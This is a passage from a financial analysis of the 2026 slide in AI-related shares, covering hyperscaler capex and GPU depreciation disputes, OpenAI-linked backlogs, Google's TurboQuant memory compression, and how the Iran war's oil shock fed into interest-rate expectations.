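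The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because equipment bought in 2026 mostly earns its revenue later. Amazon pays for land, power and chips six to 24 months before it can bill customers for them, and it expected to earn money from much of its 2026 capex in 2027 and 2028. If the three cloud businesses kept growing at 29%, they would add about $270 billion of yearly revenue in two years. But that revenue would also have to cover the companies' spending in 2025 and 2027.

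Some of the return on AI spending never appears as cloud revenue. Meta uses its chips to choose posts and target advertisements, and does not rent computing power to outsiders. Alphabet's search revenue grew 17% in the December quarter, to $63.1 billion, and Alphabet gave AI part of the credit. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of that growth would have happened without AI, so investors' doubts are hard to confirm or dispel.

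### The dispute over how long chips last

The assumed life of a chip also affects reported profit through depreciation. Assuming a longer life raises profit at first and lowers it later, without changing the total cost or free cash flow.

At this scale, small changes in the assumed life of equipment can have a large effect on reported profit. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers and network equipment from five years to five and a half. That cut its depreciation for the year by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share, to net income, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. In the same month, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. The change reduced its net income by $677 million over nine months,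 according to the accounting analyst Usvyatsky (2025) in *Depreciation of GPUs*. Amazon had also decided to retire some equipment early, which added $920 million of depreciation in the last quarter of 2024, according to Deep Quarry.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American housing before the 2008 financial crisis, used this accounting question to attack the AI boom. He argued that Nvidia was releasing new chips so quickly that each generation was economically useful for only two or three years, while the hyperscalers depreciated it over five or six. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. That averages $59 billion a year across the industry, while Alphabet alone had net income of $34.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Burry called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern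 era" (quoted in Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*).

The fraud allegation is the weakest part of Burry's case. Under American accounting rules, Usvyatsky explained, an asset's useful life is management's estimate of how long that particular company will benefit from it, and auditors have to accept the evidence for any change. When the estimate changes, the company adjusts future depreciation but does not revise past accounts. A critic who alleges an error has to show that the estimate was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time.

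Usvyatsky's own, narrower criticism was that the companies had chosen longer useful lives when most of their servers ran on CPUs, and some had not revisited the choice as GPUs took over. She expected companies that used a six-year life to shorten it, as Amazon had. theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, also expected six years to become five, even though it thought older chips would stay useful for lighter work.

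Nvidia replied in a memo to Wall Street analysts, according to American Bazaar. It argued that its customers depreciated the chips over four to six years based on how long they actually lasted, and that they still used the A100, a GPU from 2020, heavily. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts that A100s shipped six years earlier were "still running at full utilization", according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Says Its 6-Year Old A100 Chips Are Running At Full Tilt*. The oldest were closer to five and a half years old. Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025) reported on 24 November that Burry stood by his analysis.

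Nvidia was right that its chips do not wear out in three years, contrary to what some critics thought. The venture capitalist Tunguz cited a failure rate of 9% a year from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces that figure to 220 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. A restart can fix most of those interruptions. Operators at an American supercomputing centre replaced 0.36% of their A100s and 0.82% of their newer H100s a year. Google Cloud kept an older Nvidia model, the P100, in service until nine years after its launch.

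A chip that still works can be obsolete, mainly because of the electricity it uses. Hyperscalers have trouble getting enough power, and each new generation of chips does much more work per watt, so an old chip uses electricity that could run a better one. Chris Brightman, chief executive of the investment firm Research Affiliates, made this argument in a report that Tully (2026) covered in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* two weeks after the March low. He estimated the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. By his figures, an H100 earned a profit of $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth.

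Brightman's fourth-year loss includes depreciation and the cost of capital, which the owner cannot avoid by switching the chip off, so it makes sense to keep the chip running as long as its revenue covers electricity and other running costs. Nvidia's claim that A100s were busy and Brightman's claim that they failed to earn back their share of the purchase price can therefore both be true. The fourth-year loss does not make the H100 a bad purchase, because on Brightman's figures the second-year profit is about eight times as large. The return depends mostly on how much a chip earns in its first two or three years.

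Equal yearly depreciation charges seem a poor fit for AI chips. H100 systems have sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year, and American rules allow a company to charge more in the early years, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025). The same article noted that hyperscalers had more than $100 billion of unfinished construction on their books. They do not depreciate such assets until they put them to use, so profits in early 2026 did not yet reflect the full cost of the boom, however long the chips were assumed to last.

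By November 2026, the rental market offered evidence against Burry's argument. Duprey reported that, according to the head of Silicon Data, a firm that tracks GPU rents, rents for some older chips were rising. But rents also rise in a shortage, and Duprey noted that Nvidia's Rubin chips could end this one. Rajgopal (2026) added in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that even if old chips still work, that doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough.

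A short chip life can help Nvidia, because customers have to replace their chips more often. It hurts Nvidia only if customers decide the chips are not worth buying. If Burry was right, the reported profits of Microsoft or Meta were therefore at more direct risk than Nvidia's sales over the next few quarters.

### Circular financing and OpenAI

Investors also worried that chip suppliers were funding some of the demand for their own products. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends it all on Nvidia's chips. At a gross margin of 75%, the chips cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to supply. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, and it owns shares that cost $10 billion, but its cash has fallen by $2.5 billion. If the start-up does well, Nvidia has bought a large stake cheaply, but if it fails, the shares are worthless and Nvidia has lost $2.5 billion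 on a deal for which it reported a gross profit.

Investors call this circular financing. It is legal, and suppliers in many industries help customers finance their purchases. But investors may mistake the resulting sales for independent demand and pay a high multiple for them. In October 2025 Lisa Shalett, the chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, told Fortune that she was "very concerned" about the AI sector, partly for this reason (Lichtenberg, 2025, *For the first time in 20 years, AI bubble fears*).

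In its November memo, Nvidia answered that its investments were small compared with its revenue and that AI start-ups raised most of their money from others. This is a good answer for Nvidia's sales up to early 2026, because about half of its data-centre revenue came from hyperscalers, which paid mostly with their own cash.

That answer is weaker for future orders, many of which depended on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI is partly owned by Microsoft and rents computers from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which buys many of its chips from Nvidia. At the end of 2025, Microsoft had a commercial backlog of $625 billion, which is revenue customers had contracted for but Microsoft had not yet earned. About 45% of it, or $281 billion, was from OpenAI.

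Microsoft's backlog had grown by 110% in a year, but by only 28% without OpenAI. It rose by about $327 billion, and OpenAI, which Microsoft partly owns, accounted for about $250 billion of that, or roughly three quarters. The $250 billion matches the size of a new Azure contract with OpenAI that Tunguz mentions.

OpenAI had also committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon. Its commitments to the two companies came to at least $380 billion, nearly 13 times its reported yearly revenue of about $30 billion. Even if it could spread the payments evenly over eight years, it would owe more than $47 billion a year on top of its other bills. To keep its promises, OpenAI had to grow very quickly, raise a lot of money from investors, or both. A fall in AI shares makes raising money harder, which could add to investors' doubts.

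When an analyst raised this risk in January, Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, pointed to the other 55% of the backlog. She said this portion, worth about $350 billion, was larger and more diverse than most rivals' entire backlogs, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings*. That is a fair point, but the 55% included a large commitment from Anthropic, another young company that relied on investors' money.

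Microsoft had a second, unstated defence. It had more demand than it could serve, so it could rent OpenAI's share of the computers to other customers. That would work if OpenAI alone got into trouble, but much less well if OpenAI failed because people were paying less for AI in general, since other customers would then be cutting back too.

### Who keeps the gains

AI could be as useful as its makers hoped and still be a poor investment for them if competition forced them to pass the gains on to users. Brightman argued that each hyperscaler was spending mainly to protect an older business: cloud computing at Amazon, office software at Microsoft, search at Alphabet and advertising at Meta. If all four improve their products at the same pace, none can win customers from the others or charge much more. He compared them to supermarkets that have to keep restocking their shelves.

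Brightman also said that only about a third of the spending went on expansion and that the rest maintained existing capacity. This is hard to accept if maintenance means replacing old machines. Two thirds of $650 billion is $433 billion, but the four companies spent only $250 billion in 2024 and less the year before, so they did not own enough three-year-old equipment to need that much replacement. The two-thirds figure makes more sense as an estimate of how much value their equipment loses in a year. Amazon planned to double its total power capacity by the end of 2027, which is clearly expansion.

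AI companies might not keep the gains from falling costs, because competition could force them to cut prices. Alphabet cut the cost of serving each unit of output from its Gemini models by 78% in 2025. If its prices fell by the same percentage, it would have to sell about 4.5 times as much output to keep its revenue the same.

Demand was growing almost that fast. Customers who connect their own software to Alphabet's models were processing over 10 billion tokens (pieces of text) a minute at the end of 2025, up from 7 billion a quarter earlier. At that pace, usage would quadruple in a year. Revenue from Google Cloud products built on Alphabet's generative models grew by nearly 400%, so in 2025, at least, higher volume outweighed any price cuts.

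A price war would also raise the revenue needed in the earlier calculation. If only 40% of revenue remained after running costs, instead of 60%, the figure for five-year assets would rise from $286 billion to $429 billion a year.

Nvidia's investors also worried because its customers wanted to keep some of the money it was making from them. Jassy wrote that Amazon's Trainium2 chip gave about 30% more performance for the price than comparable GPUs, and that using its own chips would eventually save Amazon tens of billions of dollars of capex a year. Some of those savings would be lost sales for Nvidia. Amazon's data centres could therefore earn the returns it expected while Nvidia's shareholders did badly.

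### Why the companies kept building

The hyperscalers' best reply was that customers wanted more computing capacity than the companies could supply. Microsoft's Azure business grew by 39% in the December quarter, and the company said demand still exceeded supply. Google Cloud's backlog rose by 55% in three months, to $240 billion. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, expected "to go through the year in a supply constrained way". Two customers asked Amazon for its entire 2026 capacity of Graviton, its in-house CPU, and Amazon had to refuse.

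Amazon CEO Andy Jassy wrote in his 2025 shareholder letter that the company was not spending $200 billion "on a hunch" and already had customer commitments for a substantial part of what AWS would spend in 2026. Amazon published the letter on 9 April, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon CEO Jassy's 2025 shareholder letter* (2026), so investors did not have it in March. Shares fell that month even though investors had the backlog figures from Microsoft and Alphabet.

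Backlogs and shortages are good evidence that a new data centre will be used when it opens, but weaker evidence that it will still be in demand in its fourth or fifth year. Microsoft's backlog had an average length of about two and a half years, and the company expected to earn only a quarter of it in the next 12 months.

Spending too little was also risky. Alphabet's older services, mainly search and YouTube, earned $40.1 billion in operating income in the December quarter, an annual rate of about $160 billion. If falling behind in AI permanently cost Alphabet a tenth of that profit, the loss would have a present value of about $160 billion at a 10% discount rate. That is nearly as much as its planned capex for 2026, so its managers could reasonably spend the money even if they expected only a modest return.

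This argument is less reassuring to shareholders than to managers. Spending that prevents a loss leaves profit unchanged, but the high multiples of 2025 depended on profit growth. An investor could agree that Alphabet had to build and still decide its shares were worth less than before.

Later results supported the case for the spending. In the second quarter of 2026 AWS grew by 37%, its fastest rate in 18 quarters, and its backlog reached $496 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Its run rate had risen from $142 billion to $169 billion in half a year, matching the increase for all of 2025. Its operating margin rose from 32.9% to 39.4% over 12 months, which does not fit well with Brightman's view that Amazon loses more money as it adds computing power, though the margin did not yet include depreciation on the newest data centres. Even so, technology shares fell on 22 and 23 June as investors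 again questioned whether AI would produce enough profit, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble for a second day*.

### What fund managers thought

Bank of America surveys fund managers every month on whether companies are investing too much or too little, and the results show how common these doubts were. The bank often reports a "net" result, which is the percentage who give one answer minus the percentage who give the opposite answer.

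In the survey of 7 to 13 November 2025, which covered 202 managers with $550 billion in assets, a net 20% thought companies were overinvesting. It was the first such result since August 2005, according to Lichtenberg, and Bank of America linked it to the size and financing of capital spending on AI. When managers named the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage, the most common answer was an AI bubble, at 45%.

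The worry had grown by February 2026, just after the hyperscalers announced their spending plans. Masoni (2026) reported in *Global investors stay 'uber-bullish' but warn companies are overinvesting* that a record share of 162 managers, who oversaw $440 billion, thought companies were spending too aggressively. Bloomberg's *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (2026) put the share at about 35%. However, the investment platform interactive investor gave 35% as the share who said companies should strengthen their balance sheets, so the exact share who thought companies were overspending is uncertain.

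Bond investors were also becoming more cautious. The extra interest that hyperscalers' bonds paid over safer ones had reached a three-year high, and Bank of America's strategists predicted an "AI air pocket" later in 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Yet the managers surveyed in February were very optimistic about shares. They expected earnings to grow by more than 10%, and a net 48% held more shares than usual. Many evidently thought that companies were spending too much but that the market would rise anyway. The survey therefore shows that doubt about AI capex was widespread before the war, but not that it was enough to make managers sell shares in general.

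The next survey, of 210 managers with $589 billion in assets, ran from 6 to 12 March, after the war had begun. In it, 37% named geopolitical conflict as the biggest tail risk, followed by inflation and private credit, according to Mace News' *BofA Global Research Fund Manager Survey*. An AI bubble, which had led in February with 25%, was no longer in the top three. Managers may still have worried about a bubble, since they were naming only the biggest risk and the war was an obvious new candidate.

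By August investors had become optimistic. Jones (2026) reported in *Investors shrug off AI fears and turn bullish in August* that managers had cut their cash from 4.3% of their portfolios in March to 3.5%, and that a net 56% held more shares than normal. Nvidia's shares peaked seven weeks later, before a much deeper fall.

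## AI news that hit technology shares before and during March

Doubt about AI spending lasted for months, but AI shares often fell within a day or two of a particular announcement. Some announcements suggested that Nvidia's customers would need fewer chips, while others meant that Nvidia would sell more, and its shares sometimes fell after good news.

### The swings of November 2025

Two weeks after Nvidia's October record, share prices were swinging widely within single days. On 14 November the S&P 500 dropped 1.3% early in the session and recovered all of it by mid-afternoon (Choe, 2025). On 20 November, just after Nvidia announced a large profit and forecast more revenue than analysts expected, the index rose as much as 1.9% in the morning but ended the day down 1.6% (Newsday, 2025).

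Nvidia's results pointed to stronger demand for chips. But investors feared that AI shares had risen too high and that the US Federal Reserve might stop cutting interest rates, according to Cheddar. Bitcoin also fell, from nearly $125,000 in October to briefly below $87,000. Its value does not depend on data-centre spending, so investors were probably selling risky assets in general.

### Capex guidance and the software selloff

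In early February the hyperscalers announced spending plans that worried their shareholders but were good for Nvidia's sales, so Amazon's shares fell on 6 February while Nvidia's jumped. The relief did not last across the sector, and on 15 February Fortune carried a Bloomberg headline about a "doom loop" that was "hitting everything that touches AI".

Investors were also selling companies that AI might replace. A fund that tracks the software industry rose 2.1% on 26 February but was still down almost 22% for the year, according to CommBank's *Nvidia recoil drags Wall Street lower* (2026). Shares in Workday, which sells human-resources software, and Atlassian, which owns the project-management tool Trello, fell more than 40% between 29 October and 27 March, as Wallstreetcn reported, or about twice Nvidia's loss.

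Many software companies charge for each employee who uses their product. They lose sales if AI agents do the work of some of those employees, or if customers use AI to write their own software. According to Choe, similar fears caused sudden falls in the shares of trucking logistics and legal services companies.

If these fears were right, Nvidia should have gained, because the AI that replaced the software would run on chips like its own. Joshua Buchalter, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, made this point in late February, when he found it odd that software shares seemed to be "pricing existential declines" while AI hardware shares were priced for a rapid fall in demand (Nguyen, *Why Nvidia's stock is falling despite a historic earnings beat*).

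Both could happen eventually if competition made AI cheap enough to ruin software companies but left AI companies with too little profit to keep buying chips. Microsoft also faced both risks, since it pays for GPUs partly with cash from office software. By 27 March its shares were heading for their worst quarter since 2008. But lost software sales would take time to reduce Microsoft's chip purchases, so the software selloff was weak evidence that Nvidia's sales were about to fall.

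### Meta's chip deals

On 17 February Meta agreed to buy millions of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026). A week later Meta announced a large order from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. Meta would install up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years, with shipments for the first gigawatt starting in the second half of 2026, according to AMD (2026).

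Chapman (2026), in *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion*, thought the deal could be worth more than $100 billion, while The Manila Times' *Meta signs multi-billion-dollar deal to rent Google AI chips* (2026) put AMD's sales to Meta at up to $60 billion. Bernstein's estimate of data-centre costs implies about $82 billion of GPUs for 6 gigawatts.

AMD's shares rose 8% on the day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD shares jump 8% on $100B+ AI chip deal with Meta* (2026). The deal does not seem to have hurt Nvidia's shares much, since they rose 1.4% the next day, before Nvidia's results came out.

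The deal threatened some of Nvidia's future sales because power for data centres is scarce, and Meta cannot use the same gigawatt for both AMD's and Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia would otherwise have sold Meta $82 billion of GPUs over five years, it lost about $16 billion a year in sales, or 8% of its fiscal 2026 revenue. A second supplier also helps Meta bargain over prices.

But to win the order, AMD gave Meta the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each. Meta gains this right in stages as its purchases grow and AMD's share price reaches certain levels. The deal was in effect a discount paid in AMD shares, which suggests that customers were still hard to win from Nvidia.

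On 26 February The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta would also rent Google's AI chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs) to develop new models. Meta was considering buying TPUs for its own data centres from 2027, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*. Google Cloud executives had set a goal of taking up to 10% of Nvidia's annual revenue, or roughly $20 billion. Meta had mostly used Nvidia's GPUs to train new models, so the deal challenged Nvidia in its strongest area.

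### Nvidia's fall on 26 February

The same day, Nvidia's shares fell 5.5%, their worst loss since April 2025, even though the company's latest revenue and its outlook for the coming quarter had just beaten forecasts. The fall erased $259 billion of market value, the seventh-largest one-day loss for any American company, according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia's Market Cap Posts Biggest Drop Since March 2025*.

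The war had not begun, so it cannot explain this fall. Oil barely moved that day, and the interest rate on ten-year government bonds fell slightly. Seven shares in the S&P 500 rose for every three that fell, and Nvidia alone accounted for over four-fifths of the index's 0.5% loss. The report about Google's chips may have contributed, but Nvidia was already down more than 4% soon after the market opened, and Nguyen gave other reasons that morning.

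One reason was that investors already expected good results. The hyperscalers had announced higher capital spending a few weeks earlier, and some analysts had hoped Nvidia would forecast revenue close to $80 billion, but it forecast $78 billion. A company can beat the published average forecast and still disappoint investors who expected more.

Investors had greater doubts about later years. Analysts expected Nvidia to earn about $10 a share in 2027, and some large investors thought $12 or more was possible, according to Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein. After the fall the shares cost about $185, or 18 times the lower figure and 15 times the higher one. Those multiples are low for a company growing so fast, so investors evidently doubted either that Nvidia would earn that much or that it could keep doing so.

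Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thought the spending had put hyperscalers' free cash flow under "significant pressure", though he expected demand for inference to bring in revenue eventually. Huang told analysts that computing power led directly to revenue and that he was confident customers' cash flow would grow, according to Wallstreetcn's *Concerns about AI bubble intensify!* (2026). Amazon's cash from operations had grown, but investors were worried about its free cash flow, which had shrunk.

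Burry also warned that day about Nvidia's supply commitments, which had grown from $16.1 billion to $95.2 billion in a year. Nvidia would still owe much of that money if customers cancelled orders. At its projected revenue and margin, one quarter's products cost about $19.5 billion to supply, so the commitments were worth nearly five quarters of production. Colette Kress said Nvidia's inventory and commitments would cover shipments into 2027. Nvidia would not have made such commitments if it had expected demand to collapse, but they would increase its losses if demand did collapse.

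### OpenAI's smaller plans

In early March, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies had dropped plans to expand a data center in Abilene, Texas. Oracle, a software and cloud company, leases the site and supplies computing power to OpenAI. Talks had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs.

Oracle and OpenAI had never signed the lease for the Abilene expansion, and work continued on the site's original eight buildings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. A much larger agreement between the two companies, for 4.5 gigawatts at several American sites, was also still in force. Some reports had made the news about the expansion sound like the end of the whole project.

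OpenAI had a good reason, unrelated to weak demand, to wait rather than commit to older Blackwell chips for the expansion. The building would not have had power for about a year, and by then Nvidia expected to be selling Rubin systems. Tom's Hardware put Rubin's cost per token at about a tenth of Blackwell's.

Nvidia reportedly paid the developer, Crusoe, a $150 million deposit to reserve the site and tried to interest Meta in it, partly to keep AMD's chips out. On 27 March, Crusoe announced that Microsoft would take over the project, with two new buildings and a power plant (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). Microsoft could pay for GPUs from its own business, so the change of tenant was arguably an improvement for Nvidia.

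OpenAI's lower spending target was more serious. In November its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February OpenAI told investors it was aiming for roughly $600 billion by 2030, according to CNBC on 22 March. The second total is 57% lower than the first, but the two cover different periods. The first averages $175 billion a year, and the second about $120 billion if it covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, which would make the annual cut about 31%.

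Nvidia's agreement with OpenAI had also shrunk. In September 2025 Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In February 2026 it invested $30 billion instead, and OpenAI agreed to use 5 gigawatts of Rubin capacity. OpenAI also agreed to use about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Investors who had counted on 10 gigawatts for Nvidia had reason to lower their forecasts, though 5 gigawatts was still a very large order.

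Little of this was new by late March. Nvidia had warned in a November filing that the $100 billion deal might never happen, and OpenAI had set its lower target in February. Because this news was already public, it should not have moved share prices much in late March, unless the later reports made investors take it more seriously.

OpenAI kept pulling back, and by late April it had paused a data-centre project in Britain and withdrawn from a lease in Norway, according to Bisnow. In August Nvidia took on a payment obligation of up to $105 billion as part of a deal for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, according to Fortune (2026). The deal exposed Nvidia to some of the project's financial risk, so the worry about OpenAI's ability to pay had been reasonable.

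### The muted response to GTC

In February Moore had named Nvidia's GTC conference as an event that might lift the shares, but it did not. Huang's $1 trillion forecast there implied less growth than investors had hoped. The shares closed at $186.03 on 11 March, five days before his speech, and had fallen to about $179 by 25 March. Analysts were more impressed, and on 20 March Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS repeated his buy recommendation, with a price target of $245.

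### Google's memory compression

On 24 March Google publicised TurboQuant, a method for reducing the memory that AI models need while they run. It could shrink one part of that memory "by a factor of at least 6x", according to *TurboQuant*, a post on the company's research blog (Zandieh and Mirrokni, 2026). Memory makers' shares fell the next day and further on 26 March, according to Oninvest's *Shares of memory makers in the U.S. and Asia fell*.

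| Company | Fall on 26 March |
|---|---|
| SanDisk | 10.1%, during trading |
| Seagate | 8.3%, during trading |
| Micron | 7.2%, during trading |
| SK Hynix | more than 6%, at the close |
| Samsung Electronics | 4.7%, at the close |
| Nvidia | 4.2%, at the close |

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token it has read or written, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in a key-value cache so that it does not have to calculate them again. The cache grows with the length of the text, and for long documents it can fill much of a GPU's memory. Each number normally takes up 16 bits, and TurboQuant reduces this to about three by rounding the numbers.

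Rounding works badly when a few numbers in a list are much larger than the rest, because steps wide enough to cover the large numbers blur the differences between the small ones. Older methods store extra scaling figures for each small block of numbers, which can add one or two bits per number. TurboQuant instead treats the list as an arrow in many-dimensional space and rotates it at random. The rotation keeps the arrow's length but spreads it more evenly across the coordinates, which then follow a known bell-shaped pattern. One rounding table, prepared in advance, therefore works for every list.

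Rounding also biases the scores that set how much weight a model gives each earlier token. TurboQuant uses one bit per number to keep a rough record of the rounding error, which removes the bias on average.

The underlying paper came out in April 2025, eleven months before the shares fell. In it, Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *TurboQuant*, proved a limit on the average squared error of the rounding step. For a list scaled to length one, with b bits per number:

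error ≤ 2.7 / 4^b

Each additional bit per number cuts TurboQuant's error limit to a quarter. The TurboQuant paper also proves that no rounding method using b bits per number can guarantee an error below 1 / 4^b for every list. A perfect method would therefore save at most about 0.7 bits per number compared with TurboQuant's guarantee, so investors had little reason to fear a much better version of the same idea.

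The tests support somewhat less than the headline figure of sixfold compression. On a set of long-text tasks, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 50.06 both with its full cache and with the cache compressed 4.6 times, to 3.5 bits per number. At 2.5 bits, a compression of 6.4 times, the score fell slightly to 49.44. These were small models, and the results may not carry over exactly to the largest ones.

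More importantly, TurboQuant compresses only the cache. Suppose a model's parameters take up 60 gigabytes of a GPU's memory and the cache 40. Shrinking the cache sixfold would reduce the total by a third, from 100 gigabytes to about 67. TurboQuant does not reduce the memory used in training, and it was not in wide use in March, according to Quartz.

By 27 March Micron's shares had fallen for six sessions in a row, losing over 20%, according to Benzinga's *Micron Stock's Rally Looked Unstoppable* (2026), so the selloff must have begun before Google's announcement on 24 March. Ben Barringer of the investment firm Quilter Cheviot thought shareholders were mainly taking profits after a long rise, and called Google's method "evolutionary, not revolutionary".

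The link to Nvidia was even weaker. Banerjee (2026), in *AI Memory Rout Wipes 9% Off Nvidia Stock*, blamed TurboQuant and OpenAI's pullback for Nvidia's decline between 25 and 30 March, which was about 7.6% on closing prices. Nvidia buys memory for its systems and had been struggling with shortages and rising prices, so weaker demand for memory would have lowered its costs. But a GPU with more free memory can serve more users at once, so customers might need fewer GPUs.

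### Whether cheaper AI means fewer chips

Optimists responded by citing the Jevons paradox. In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal because people found many new uses for cheaper power. JPMorgan's trading desk applied the idea to memory chips, and Shawn Kim of Morgan Stanley argued that a lower cost per token could lead more people to use AI, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in *Memory* (2026).

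The paradox does not always hold. The number of chips needed equals the number of tokens people use multiplied by the chips needed per token. If an improvement halves the chips needed per token, usage has to double to keep chip demand level. If usage triples, chip demand rises by half, but if usage grows by only 50%, chip demand falls by a quarter.

Recent evidence supported the optimists. Alphabet sharply cut the cost of serving its Gemini models in 2025, then planned to nearly double its capex. The models were also improving, which would have attracted more users anyway, so lower costs may not have caused the growth. But in March 2026 the hyperscalers had more customers than they could serve, so they could use any freed capacity immediately. A fall in chip demand was more likely later, once supply had caught up.

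Nvidia's own Rubin chips also lower the cost per token, so if that were bad for chip demand, Rubin would be a bigger threat to Nvidia than TurboQuant. However, Nvidia can charge more for a better chip, while it earns nothing directly when a customer uses new software to get more out of an old one.

The pessimists had a stronger case against memory makers than against Nvidia. A shortage had raised memory prices, and in a tight market even a modest drop in demand can make prices fall sharply.

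### Meta's legal trouble

Some of the bad news for hyperscalers was unrelated to AI. A verdict over social media went against Meta and Google, and Wallstreetcn cited legal challenges as well as AI spending when it reported that Meta's shares had fallen 29% since the Nasdaq-100's October peak.

The verdict did not change how many chips either company needed. It could affect Nvidia only indirectly, if further cases led to very large damages or forced changes that reduced advertising revenue, which pays for much of the two companies' capital spending. Part of Meta's 29% fall therefore reflects its legal risks rather than doubt about AI spending.

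## How the Iran war reached technology shares

The war affected technology shares mainly through interest rates. Expensive oil raises inflation, and investors who expect more inflation demand higher bond yields and pay less for profits that are years away. The war also threatened chip factories in Asia and data centres around the Persian Gulf, but those threats did little lasting damage to Nvidia's sales.

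### From the Strait of Hormuz to the price of oil

Iran answered the first strikes by attacking ships in the strait with drones, missiles and small boats. Insurance became unaffordable or impossible to get, and crews refused to sail, according to Brookings, an American think tank. The International Energy Agency's commentary *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) put the flow of oil at about 20 million barrels a day before the war and an average of 2.7 million from March to May.

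American government data show a much smaller drop because they average the whole quarter, which includes two months of normal traffic. Bloomberg's *Hormuz Oil Flows Fell Nearly 30% in Q1, EIA Says* gave 14.6 million barrels a day for the first quarter of 2026, down from 20.7 million in the quarter before. If ships carried 20.7 million barrels a day in January and February and 2.7 million in March, the quarter averages 14.5 million, so the two sources agree.

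Gulf producers had nowhere to store the oil they could not ship, so they pumped less. World supply fell by 10.1 million barrels a day in March, or about 9%, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for April. On 11 March the agency's members agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks, enough to cover that loss for about 40 days.

Brent crude, the main international benchmark, cost about $70 a barrel before the war. It rose to nearly $120 in early March, then fell to about $92, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for March. Later in the month the price moved with the prospects for peace. At the start of the week of 23 March, President Trump described talks as productive, but Iran denied that direct talks were under way and dismissed an American ceasefire proposal. On 26 March Brent rose 4.8% to $101.89 and the S&P 500 fell 1.7%, its worst day since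 January, according to AP's *Wall Street falls to its worst drop since the Iran war*.

The next day, Roytburg (2026) reported Brent near $111 in *The big stock market correction that Trump can’t talk his way out*. American crude rose only about 3% between the two reports, so the Brent prices are probably for contracts with different delivery months. Either way, oil cost roughly 45% to 60% more than before the war.

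### From oil to inflation and interest rates

On 26 March the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast that American inflation would rise from 2.6% in 2025 to 4.2% in 2026 (*US inflation will surge to 4.2% on energy shock, warns OECD*, The Irish Times, 2026). Eight days earlier, officials at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had projected lower inflation, according to CFO Dive.

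The OECD's 4.2% forecast assumed that oil and gas prices would start falling in mid-2026, and the OECD warned that a longer disruption would mean more inflation and less growth. It expected the rise in inflation to be temporary, with the rate across the G20 group of large economies falling from 4.0% in 2026 to 2.7% in 2027. The first figures were consistent with the forecast. Fortune (2026) reported that American consumer prices were 3.3% higher in March than a year earlier, and that petrol was a major cause.

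Traders had begun 2026 expecting several cuts to the Fed's policy rate, which was then between 3.5% and 3.75%. Higher oil prices made cuts less likely, because cuts encourage borrowing and spending, which can make inflation worse. Reuters' *Iran fallout pushes market views of next Fed rate cut further away* (2026) described heavy selling of interest-rate futures by 3 March. On 18 March futures prices implied a 48% chance of no cut all year, up from 30% the day before, according to the research firm Morningstar. *‘A month ago, no one would have believed this’* (Angelo, 2026) reported that on 19 March a rate rise in June looked more likely than a cut.

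By 24 March traders saw a 26% chance that the policy rate would end the year higher, up from zero a week earlier, according to Axios' *Futures markets bet on an interest rate increase* (2026). Wealth Professional later put the chance at 52%, the first reading above 50%.

The jump from zero overstates how suddenly the worry appeared. At the Fed's meeting of 17 and 18 March, options prices already implied about a 30% chance of a rate rise by early 2027, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). The options covered a slightly longer period, and their prices partly reflect how much traders will pay to insure against outcomes they consider unlikely.

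Fed officials were calmer than traders. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, said that the "vast majority" of them did not have a rate rise as their main forecast. Central banks usually tolerate a jump in energy prices, because it lifts the price level once and leaves households with less to spend on other things. The exception is when people come to expect high inflation and set prices and wages accordingly, and American inflation had already been above the Fed's 2% target for five years. Traders turned out to have been mostly too early. In October almost all Fed officials expected further rate rises, according to TD Economics' *U.S. FOMC Meeting Minutes (October 28, 2026)* (2026), though by then shortages caused by AI investment were also pushing up prices.

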